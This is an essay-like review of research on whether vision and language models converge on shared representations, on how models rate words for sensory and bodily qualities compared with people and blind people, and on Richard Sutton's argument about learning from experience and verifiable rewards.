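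Koepke and colleagues then looked at what the models share, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences, agreement between a vision model and a language model was 83 to 92% of that between two vision models. On a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of images, it was only 51 to 58%. Longer captions increased agreement, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Language models agreed closely with one another about the fine differences within a class, and so did vision models. Both kinds of model therefore capture these fine differences but organise them differently.

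Koepke and colleagues compare this with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world (*Umwelt*). A tick's world consists largely of warmth and a bat's of echoes, and the two overlap only in part. They also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs and found that the old trend no longer held for newer models, whose alignment with vision levelled off even as their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests kept rising.

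### Which structure converges?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that the contrast between local and global measures had mixed up two things, because nearest-neighbour alignment is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper added measures for the missing combinations. Its global measure without distances counts the links shared by the two models' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every item. This overlap generally grew with model size, even after calibration.

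Taking account of distance weakened the agreement, both locally and globally. Each shared neighbour received a weight

weight = exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two models' distances after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 5%, the weight is 0.61 at a tolerance of 0.1 but only 0.008 at a tolerance of 0.01. On average, 39% of the local alignment remained at the first tolerance and 6% at the second. The models therefore agree much better on which items are related than on how closely.

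Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, re-examined all four positions in October and found a difficulty with each:

- The original hypothesis implies agreement on every distance, but its main evidence concerns only neighbours.
- About 88% of the spanning-tree links that two models share simply join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new global measure is largely a local one.
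- Calibrating the best match among many layers can remove a trend or even reverse it. In one family of language models, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85. At layers fixed in advance, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families tested, so global convergence remains an open question.
- Part of the collapse on large sets comes from the finer scale of comparison, since ten neighbours out of millions are much closer than ten out of a thousand.

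The last point seems to support Koepke and colleagues more than it undermines them, because vision and language models align less under finer comparisons. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384, alignment between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about 90%. Their estimates imply a fall of roughly 60% for pairs of vision models and 4% for copies of one language model trained from different random starts.

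More worryingly, when Shi and colleagues skipped the routine step of trimming extreme values from the vectors, the size trend in one family of language models reversed at the middle layers. This happened with both nearest-neighbour alignment and CKA. Trends with model size are therefore somewhat suspect until they hold under several reasonable ways of processing the data.

### Why predicting text aligns only partly

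*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), another October paper, offered a reason for the partial agreement. Balestriero and LeCun studied networks that learn to give similar vectors to paired inputs, such as two people's captions of one scene or two fragments of one caption. Two people's captions share little except the scene, but fragments of one caption also share the writer's choice of words. Training on fragments therefore encourages the network to encode wording, which has no counterpart in a photograph.

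Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under ideal conditions, networks trained separately on images and text learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training pairs link the same scenes. Next-token prediction does not meet this condition because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, so recognising the author's style also helps a model predict the next word.

Their experiments fit this account. They trained a text network with 109 million parameters on the text accompanying 940 million web images. Its alignment with DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. The training objective therefore affects alignment a great deal, although the small network had the advantage of training on text written to go with pictures. The theorem also assumes that each observation fully determines the scene, which no caption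 does.

### What better captions reveal

Short or careless captions may hide agreement between language models and vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model on three sets of captions. With long, careful descriptions by human writers, alignment with the vision model correlated with the language models' scores on a broad knowledge test at r = 0.66. The correlation was 0.46 for Wikipedia captions and 0.26 for short machine-written ones. Cutting the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered their correlation only to 0.59, so the quality of a caption seems to matter more than its length.

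Alignment also correlated with scores on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on arithmetic word problems. This makes sense if the two kinds of model share general knowledge about things that people photograph and describe.

With good captions, the best scores between a language model and a vision model exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Those best scores also exceeded the scores of CLIP, which learns from matched photographs and captions.

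These results are compatible with the collapse at 15 million pairs. Herbst and colleagues compared ten neighbours in sets of 1,024, so they measured agreement within the nearest 1%, a level that Koepke and colleagues also found to be stable. Vision and language models share coarse categories but much less of the fine organisation. Both group cars together and keep them apart from cathedrals. Among the cars, pose is useful for a vision model to track because it changes most of the pixels, while make is useful for a language model to track because it changes what people write. It is less certain whether the coarse agreement keeps growing as language models improve, since that depends on the captions and on how researchers process the vectors.

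### From agreement to grounding

Huh and colleagues inferred from convergence that language models would achieve "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without paired images. The evidence supports part of this. If a model trained on text arranges scenes somewhat as a vision model does, its vectors carry information about those scenes. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such information necessary but not sufficient for referential grounding.

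Some experiments go further and match the two models' vectors without data on which caption belongs to which image. Balestriero and LeCun report that after such matching, language models ranked the correct name for a photograph among the top five out of 100 up to 56% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Their own text network reached 64%. This is the best reply so far to the picture of a "carousel of numbers", because it shows that the relations among the vectors are distinctive enough to indicate which photographs they go with, at least among 100 classes. But Koepke and colleagues note that such methods have worked only in restricted settings. Somebody also has to supply the photographs and do the matching, because the language model can't.

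The agreement is also less independent than it appears, because sighted people wrote the captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) treats each caption as a noisy observation of a scene and uses several captions per scene to correct for the noise. This correction can change which language model scores highest. Kutlu notes that the corrected score measures agreement with the caption people would be expected to write, not with the scene itself. Averaging removes individual writers' quirks but can't restore a detail that all of them leave out.

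People also choose what to photograph. Image collections contain many dogs and wedding cakes but relatively few undersides of tables, and captions have a similar bias. A language model and a vision model could therefore agree partly because both learned what interests people. This can't be the whole explanation, since a camera records light regardless of what the photographer believes. But the shared bias makes the agreement weaker evidence than it would be if the text and images were unrelated.

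Agreeing with a vision model grounds a language model only if the vision model is grounded too. Harnad would say it isn't, because it can't act on anything it sees. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that even CLIP has referential grounding. If they are right, a language model can't acquire reference merely by scoring higher than CLIP on alignment.

It is also unclear what the models are supposed to be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on this. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that if the "statistical model of reality" is inside the networks, either the networks literally have knowledge or the phrase is a metaphor, and that neither reading makes the hypothesis much clearer.

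Finally, two models can agree because they both lack the same information. If writers describe safe and poisonous berries in the same words, and the berries also look alike in photographs, both models will place them side by side. This agreement will raise the alignment score, even though neither model represents a difference that matters to an animal, which, unlike the models, has to eat.

### Adding an agent with needs

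A comparison with a need-driven agent would have to include items like the berries, whose similarity to other items depends on whether one compares appearance, description or consequences. Researchers would record the agent's internal states as it met each object, then compare the object's nearest neighbours in those states with its nearest neighbours in the vision and language models. They would need enough items, or a small enough k, to test fine distinctions, because finding that all three systems separate food from furniture would reveal little about the effect of needs.

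They would also have to vary the agent's condition. An orange supplies both energy and water, so a hungry agent might represent it as close to bread and a thirsty one as close to a glass of water. A prompt that mentions thirst could also change which objects a language model represents as close to an orange. They would need to test whether the two shifts match, and whether they extend to objects whose effects on the body nobody has described.

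One control would be a second agent with the same body and the same route through the world but no needs. Hunger also affects an agent's route, so matching the routes would help separate the effect of needs from the effect of the route. Comparing two need-driven agents trained separately would show how much agreement is possible between systems of the same kind, and shuffling the items would show how much to expect by chance. Researchers would also have to alter the agent's internal states, as with Othello-GPT, to check that its choices depend on them.

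None of the 2026 experiments on vision and language described above included such an agent. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem doesn't cover models that predict the results of actions. They mention that a system acting through a camera must track the camera's viewpoint, which no caption determines. Viewpoint gets in the way when aligning images with text, but a system needs it to reach for a cup. Huh and colleagues noted in 2024 that robotics had not shown the same convergence as vision and language.

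Studies of the brain come closer to testing the effect of bodily needs, because people have them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as a third projection of reality, alongside images and text. It argues that, if the hypothesis is right, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain data better. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) looks for a shared geometry in the brain recordings themselves, without using a model's features as the standard. But unlike language models, people have eyes, bodies and an evolutionary history as well as needs. A match or mismatch with the brain could come from any of these, so it can't show what hunger or thirst contributes.

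## How models' concepts compare with human concepts of sensing, moving and feeling

Researchers can ask models and people the same questions, rather than comparing a model's vectors with photographs or brain recordings. Psychologists ask people how much a word such as "flower" has to do with smell or with the hands, and several teams have now given language models the same questionnaires. The answers show how much a system without a nose or hands can report about smelling and handling things, but what they show about the system's own representations is less clear.

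### Rating words by sense and body part

Psychologists call a large table of people's ratings of words a set of norms. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 on eleven dimensions. Six are senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (sensing the inside of the body). The other five are actions of the hand and arm, the foot and leg, the mouth and throat, the rest of the head, and the torso. The Glasgow norms cover 5,553 words and include more general properties, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easily people can imagine what it refers to.

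Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers for *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*. Each word's average ratings form its profile. "Breakfast" scored 4.5 for taste and 1.0 for the legs and feet, and "longing" scored 0.55 for taste and 4.15 for interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state.

### Where models agree with people

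The best-known comparison is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They collected ratings of about 4,442 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are all now old. They mainly measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model and people put the words in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.91 for ease of imagining, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm. Agreement was not high for every non-sensorimotor property, since the correlation for excitement was only 0.64.

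For a second measure, Xu and colleagues compared words on several properties together. "Pasta" and "roses" both score highly for smell, but "pasta" is more like "noodles" when taste and appearance are included. They calculated the distance between every pair of words for each model and each person, then correlated the models' distances with the people's. The correlation was highest for the Glasgow properties. For the two OpenAI models, it was only about 0.02 lower for the senses but 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was between 0.2 and 0.25 lower for both.

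People also disagree with one another, so the fairest standard may be how well two individuals agree. GPT-4 met this standard for all seven Glasgow properties, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. The other three models met it for no sense or body part. The paper's title, which says that models fail to recover sensorimotor features, therefore describes those three much better than it describes GPT-4.

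Xu and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's advantage to training on images. They classify GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on text and images, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text alone. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was larger for dimensions that people's ratings tied more closely to sight. The strength of this tie accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 dimensions, but only 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

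The 70% is weaker evidence that learning from images matters than it seems, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. It is also unclear which models had learned from images. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as trained only on text. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. In tests of sensory contrasts in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), models trained on images did no better than their text-only counterparts.

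### What models mention unprompted

A rating question specifies which dimension to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested what 21 models mention when no dimension is specified. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations per noun, using the same instructions people had received in an earlier experiment. Another language model sorted the answers into sensing and movement, inner states and emotions, social life, and associations with other words. For "art", a colourful painting counts as sensing and movement, and a feeling of awe counts as inner states and emotions.

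For each category, the researchers correlated the share of people's answers in that category with the model's share across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. Comparing the answers noun by noun reveals errors that totals would hide. For example, if people answered "panic" with inner feelings and "theory" with related words, a model that did the opposite would have the right totals but a correlation of −1.

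The best model scored 0.38, GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26. Two groups of people would score about 0.97 against each other. A second experiment with 235 abstract words gave similar results, 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people. The models gave too many word associations and too few inner states, and their answers were more like one another's than like people's. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

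The same models did far better when rating than when listing. On 751 nouns and 14 dimensions, the best model scored 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models scored higher. For the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

The low score for listing may partly reflect what the ceiling measures, which is agreement between groups of people. Even ten runs of one model may be more like one person giving many answers than a group. The rating ceiling has the same problem, though individual quirks probably matter more when people can say whatever they like. Chatbot training may also lower the score. Models with only pretraining were moderately closer to people, but they needed worked examples in the prompt, which could have influenced their answers.

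The contrast still suggests that models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two Gemma 3 models using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into features. For most dimensions, the best-matching feature correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, sometimes better than the model's own ratings did. Picking the best match from many features inflates these correlations, but the features also affected the output. When the researchers strengthened the feature for inner states, the share of answers about inner states rose by 9.4 percentage points.

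A model can therefore have information without using it, and its training objective may reward having the information much more than using it. Predicting text rewards a model for knowing that panic involves a racing heart, if writers mention it, but not for thinking of the racing heart first when somebody says "panic". An animal, by contrast, has to act on its thirst without being asked whether thirst is relevant.

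### What word vectors contain and what fine-tuning repairs

Two studies from 2026 did not involve asking a model questions. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict the Lancaster ratings from word vectors learned from text. On words not used in training, its typical error was about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for always guessing the average. They also asked 281 students to choose, from seven invented words such as "crilollering", the three most related to a given dimension, such as hearing. The students' choices correlated with the network's predictions for six of the eleven dimensions.

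Chen and colleagues did something similar for 2,859 Chinese words with a simple regression. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight.

For taste and smell, the English predictions had the smallest errors, while the Chinese ones were worst at ranking words. Both results can be true because most words have almost nothing to do with taste or smell. More than 80% of the Chinese words scored below 1 for these two senses. If four words have taste ratings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, predicting 0.25 for all of them gives tiny errors but no information about their order.

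These predictions show what information the vectors contain but, like the probes on Othello-GPT, don't show that a model uses it. They also complicate one explanation Xu and colleagues gave for weak movement ratings, that people seldom write about movement. In the Chinese study, the vectors predicted ratings for every body part better than ratings for taste, so ordinary text contains a fair amount of information about the use of arms and legs.

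In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues tried to bring out such information by training GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings. Before this training, the model's ratings for sight had a rank correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though sight was the easiest dimension to predict from Chinese word vectors. They trained one copy on ratings of 2,358 English words and another on ratings of their Dutch equivalents, then tested both on 1,572 other words. The table shows how closely the models' distances between words matched people's.

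| Training | English test | Dutch test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

After training on English ratings, the model's ratings correlated with people's at above 0.8 on seven of the eleven dimensions and at least 0.56 on the rest. Training on Dutch ratings, which cover only the senses, also raised its agreement with people on movement ratings in English from 0.105 to 0.345.

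The model had never seen ratings for the test words, so it must have relied largely on what it already knew about them. The training gave it no physical contact with anything, but seems to have taught it how to turn that knowledge into numbers like the ones people give. Wu and colleagues take the results as evidence that training on ratings can steer a model towards "more embodied, grounded patterns", but this more modest reading fits them at least as well.

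The improvement also depended on the format of the training. A third copy of the model learned from 800 multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge. When asked for ratings, it improved from 0.32 to 0.53 on touch but did no better than the original model on five dimensions, including interoception. This was the study's main failure of transfer. The format may not be the only reason, because the English ratings supplied about 32 times as many training examples.

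### Feelings inside the body

Interoception is the most relevant dimension for a comparison with bodily needs, because it is how an animal senses hunger and thirst. "Hungry" was one of the examples used to introduce raters to the Lancaster scale, but the ratings cover much more than bodily needs. Interoception was the strongest dimension for 39% of the Chinese words, and it is especially prominent in words for abstract concepts. It was also the hardest dimension to predict from the other ten. It had a correlation of −0.17 with sight and between −0.17 and 0.17 with each of the five kinds of movement.

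Text seems to carry a good deal of information about feelings that nobody else can observe. In the experiment with invented words, interoception had the strongest correlation of any dimension, at 0.73. In 2023, GPT-4's interoception ratings were nearly as close to an individual's as one person's were to another's, while the other three models fell far short. But when models choose what to mention, inner states are their clearest omission.

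Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, tested how feelings relate to a judgement rather than to a word. In an earlier experiment, 511 people rated the beauty of photographs from a set of 347, chose the emotions they felt and marked on a picture of a body where they felt something. Abe and colleagues asked similar questions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were frontier models in mid-2025.

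The models rated the photographs' beauty about 1.3 points higher than people did on a nine-point scale, but their ratings otherwise followed the human average closely. For both people and models, higher beauty ratings went with more joy and satisfaction and less disgust. The bodily reports were quite different. People who found a photograph beautiful tended to report sensations in the upper abdomen and nowhere else in particular. Most of the model conditions showed no such link, and the models instead tended to report weaker sensations in the hands and feet for more beautiful photographs.

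Abe and colleagues suggest that people put such feelings into words too rarely and too inconsistently for a model to learn the pattern from text. They also note that developers have trained some models to avoid implying that they have a body, which could distort answers about bodily sensations whatever the models had learned. The models also gave a number for each of seven body parts, while people clicked on a picture. The reports do differ, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models' lack of a body.

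Even if a model's ratings agreed perfectly with human ratings, the main difference between knowing about hunger and being hungry would remain. The interoception rating for "hungry" is an average over many people, and it does not change when someone eats. An animal has to tell how hungry it is now, but a model can match these fixed ratings without tracking the state of anything.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

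People who have never seen colour provide a natural test of how much people can learn from language. Colour has no equivalent in touch or hearing, so what they know about it must come mostly from other people's words. Blind adults know a lot about colour, including that orange is more like red than like blue, and blind children start to use colour words at about the same age as sighted children.

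Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Half of the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and half don't, such as an instruction manual. The estimates of individual blind people had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's correlation with individuals was 0.5 for both groups. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them.

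Blind and sighted people differed more in their explanations than in their numbers. A sighted person said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person reasoned that the books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people work out how things look from what the makers intended, as well as remembering what others have told them. They leave open whether GPT-4 does anything similar or relies on the enormous amount of text it was trained on.

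People could certainly learn some of their associations with colours from word patterns. *Learning about color from language* (2025) predicted which adjectives blind and sighted people associate with which colours, using word vectors alone. Vectors trained on fiction did better than GPT-4. The associations came largely from indirect links, as when two words seldom appear together but both appear near a third. Blind people may also rely on such patterns more than sighted people do. In *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, having many close neighbours in the patterns of written language sped up recognition of a word more for blind people than for sighted people.

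Blind people can also know facts about colour without making full use of them. Kim (2019) describes a study in which blind people took colour into account less than sighted people when judging how similar objects are, even if they could say correctly that bananas are yellow. They had learned the fact through language but had never had to find a ripe banana by looking. In other free tasks, though, blind people differ from the models. Bedny (2019) reports that blind Italian speakers gave sensible answers when listing features for verbs of seeing. For "to peep", they gave "to watch", "secretly" and "not to be seen".

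This evidence shows that people can learn about a sense they lack. It doesn't show that a system with no senses at all can learn from language, because, as Harnad pointed out, blind people bring plenty of direct experience to the words they hear. They have handled books, eaten bananas, wanted things and had their attention caught.

Children's vocabularies support Harnad's point. According to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), blind children know fewer words for things that people can see but never touch, such as the moon. The gap is narrow because children can touch most objects. A system that learned only from text has this limitation with every object, since it can neither see nor touch any of them.

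GPT-4, which has no body or bodily needs, answered the questions about colour reasonably well. If it was trained only on text, as Hauptman and colleagues say, this is good evidence that text contains the information needed to answer them. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 and a blind person know the same thing in the same way, especially since GPT-4 needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

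### Ratings and experience

Comparing blind and sighted people also directly tests what ratings measure. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 people blind from early in life and 17 sighted people to rate 100 Dutch nouns. The two groups gave similar ratings for sight, but blind people gave higher ratings for touch in every category except animals, so their own experience affected some answers.

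The researchers asked how much "people" experience each object by seeing, because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise always answer zero. Someone who has never seen an object can therefore give it a high rating for sight by correctly reporting how others experience it.

Xu and colleagues had to make the same change for a similar reason. When they asked the models how much "you" experience something, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead. They argue that the answers still reflect the models' internal representations. That is surely true, but representing how people experience flowers is different from experiencing flowers, and the reworded question measures only the first. A model's wording is no better guide to whether it has experiences, since GPT-4 explained one of its estimates about instruction manuals by referring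 to "most I've seen".

Ratings are more than verbal reports when they help predict something else. Chen and colleagues found that people's sensorimotor ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in how quickly people recognised words, beyond what word length and frequency explained. Turning up a model's feature for inner states is the same kind of test, because it changes what the model lists without asking it to rate anything.

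In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) also avoided ratings. They checked whether ImageBind, a model trained to link text with images and sounds, represented "Joanne never took milk in her coffee" as closer to a picture of black coffee than to one of milky coffee. The sentence implies black coffee without naming a colour. The model was sensitive to implied colour and shape, but not to implied size, orientation or loudness. For example, it did not reliably link a sentence about a man swinging a bat with a picture of a horizontal bat, although most people who have swung a bat would know its orientation.

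## What changes when a text-trained model learns from consequences

A person who swings a bat learns whether it hit the ball, but a language model pretrained on a description of the swing learns only which word the writer used next. Richard Sutton argues that this makes text the wrong starting point for building an intelligent agent. Since he made that argument, text-trained models have proved major theorems and steered a small robot, and both kinds of result are relevant to it.

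### No right thing to say

Sutton made his case in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. It comes down to four claims:

1. Knowledge has to be right or wrong about something. For an agent, what happens after it acts settles which.
2. Text shows a model what a person said in some situation, not what would follow from an action of the model's own.
3. Pretraining therefore has no ground truth, because nothing in it makes one thing the right thing to say.
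4. A prior is an initial belief about the truth, which experience then corrects. Without ground truth there is nothing for the belief to be about, so pretraining gives a model no real prior.

The claim about actions is the most solid of these. Suppose a hospital's notes on 200 patients record who received a drug and who died, but not how ill each patient was.

| Patients | Given the drug | Of these, died | Not given it | Of these, died |
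|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Mildly ill | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 33 | 100 | 20 |

The drug lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% among the severely ill and from 10% to 5% among the mildly ill. But doctors give it mostly to the severely ill, so a model that predicts the notes learns that a third of patients on the drug die, compared with a fifth of the others. Those rates are accurate for the notes but would be terrible advice on whether to give the drug. A doctor who gave it to a random half of each group would see 22.5% die with it and 35% without it.

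Text can make up for this, because journals publish the results of such trials and a model can read them, but somebody still has to run the trials.

### Patel's replies

Patel replied that a language model could hardly predict trillions of tokens of internet text without building a model of the world. Sutton answered that people have models of the world and language models only mimic people. The Othello experiments support Patel's view, at least for a small closed world. Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves, so it had no knowledgeable player to mimic, but it still came to represent the board.

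Patel also described next-token prediction as prediction corrected by surprise. Sutton sees the next token as what the model should say, not as the world's response. He is right about a model in conversation, whose weights stay the same whatever the user says next, but in pretraining a surprising token does change the weights. Sutton added that language models don't predict how a person will respond to them. Pretraining does score the model on predicting responses, since interview transcripts and forum threads contain them, but they are not responses to anything the model itself said.

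Most of Sutton's third claim holds, because pretraining's ground truth concerns only the text. The fourth is harder to defend. A traveller who reads a guidebook on the plane can't check the museum's opening hours until she gets there, but her belief about them is still a good prior, and she can correct it if she finds the door locked. Patel similarly argued that pretraining lets a model get some answers right, which later training can build on.

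Sutton rejected this in the interview, but he granted that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad. He objects that in practice it has always turned out badly, because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and neglect methods that scale. This is the theme of his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". One of his favourite examples is AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself and surpassed AlphaGo, which had used human games. The pattern is serious, but past projects can't settle what will happen with this one.

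They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that hunting seals in the Arctic takes too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the account but called such learning a small addition to trial and error, since nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes. Humans evidently learn in both ways, but in roughly the reverse order of a language model, which learns to imitate text before it learns from consequences. Pezzulo and colleagues also stress this difference in order.

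### The argument in 2026

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that it and learning "should be friends". His main complaint is now that a language model's weights stop changing once people start using it. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

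This version is easier to defend, and it no longer rules out starting from text. Javed acknowledges that a model can use new information in its context (the text it is currently processing), and that the coding tool Cursor already updates one model's weights from its users' behaviour. But Cursor pools data from many users, because updating a network on one example at a time tends to destroy what it learned earlier. Sutton says this problem can be cured, and part of the proposed cure is to give every weight its own learning rate, which the network must also learn. Javed therefore expects that developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than adapt an existing one.

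No such model exists yet at any scale. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton said at the lecture that he couldn't show large-scale examples of his own design mainly because reliable continual learning was lacking. He also described language models as both an example of the bitter lesson, because they scale with computing power, and a counterexample, because they depend on human knowledge.

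### Grounded rewards

If a model can't learn from text what works, it needs another source of feedback. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose "grounded rewards", which are signals from the environment about what an action led to. They contrast these with "prejudgement", in which an expert scores an action before anyone has seen its effects. For example, an expert who scores a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward.

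Both scores come from a person, but they differ in whether that person has experienced the result. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits an agent to strategies the rater already appreciates. If a cook would mark down a recipe because it contains beetroot, the agent will never learn that people like the cake.

Their examples of grounded signals include heart rate, exam results, profit, carbon dioxide levels and "likes". These signals differ greatly in what they show. The person eating the cake can reliably judge whether it is tasty, but not whether it is healthy. An exam result shows what a student can do in the exam, and a like may show only that a post was flattering. A grounded reward is therefore a real consequence of the action, but not necessarily the one people care about.

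Silver and Sutton suggest letting users steer the choice of signals. If a user asks to get fitter, an agent might track heart rate, sleep and steps, and use the user's satisfaction to adjust how much each one counts. This helps when the user notices something is wrong, but it doesn't help much with harm the user can't feel, such as slowly rising blood pressure.

Silver and Sutton argue more generally that an agent that learns by imitating people inherits their mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and further imitation would not have corrected it. People got past such explanations by making predictions and checking them. They conclude that an agent with no way to do the same would become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

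### Learning from a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the simplest way to give a language model something to check its answers against. In one common form, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 or 0. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

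In the earlier problem about pairs of whole numbers, the equation 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 describes two lines through the origin. One contains 67 of the pairs and the other 51, and both include the origin, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. If three of eight attempts end in 117, the average score is 0.375. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and each wrong one gets −0.375.

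The adjustment for each token is the same as in pretraining, multiplied by the attempt's weight. Pretraining gives every sentence in the corpus a weight of 1, whether it is true or false, so the check rewards a distinction between true and false that prediction alone does not.

If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some arithmetic illustrates Patel's point about priors. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it one time in a million has a 0.0016% chance. A network that picked each token at random from K2-Horizon's vocabulary would write any particular 100-token proof about once in 10⁵⁴⁰ attempts. Pretraining makes success common enough for the model to learn from the check.

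A check that tests only the final answer can reward faulty reasoning. Suppose a model miscounts the pairs on the first line as 66 and then misses that the lines share the origin. The two mistakes cancel out, so the model gets the correct answer, 117, and training reinforces both mistakes. A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Where no automatic check exists, developers may use a model judge or a majority vote among the model's answers, but these methods have their own problems.

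AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience, also began with human work. This Google DeepMind system, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people. It still learned by trial and error, generating another 100 million proofs by trying out steps in a formal proving system.

### Proofs that nobody had written

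At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton said that current AI models pass on human knowledge but cannot discover new knowledge (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). He said this is because they lack goals and rewards, and so cannot check facts on their own.

Three months later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is satisfied, where each condition involves three variables. Trying all the choices for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis held that no method could avoid exponential growth. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that OpenAI published a version of the proof for Lean. An Anthropic model reached the same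 result independently, according to Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*. No text contained this result, so Sutton's July claim was wrong as a general statement by October.

His wider argument allows for this better than the July remark does. In 2025, he had already treated mathematics as an exception, telling Patel that proving theorems is more like ordinary planning and that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. In the Sequoia interview, he explains that an agent doing mathematics doesn't have to learn what its actions do, because Lean determines how each step changes the state of the proof. An agent in the physical world has to learn the effects of its actions for itself.

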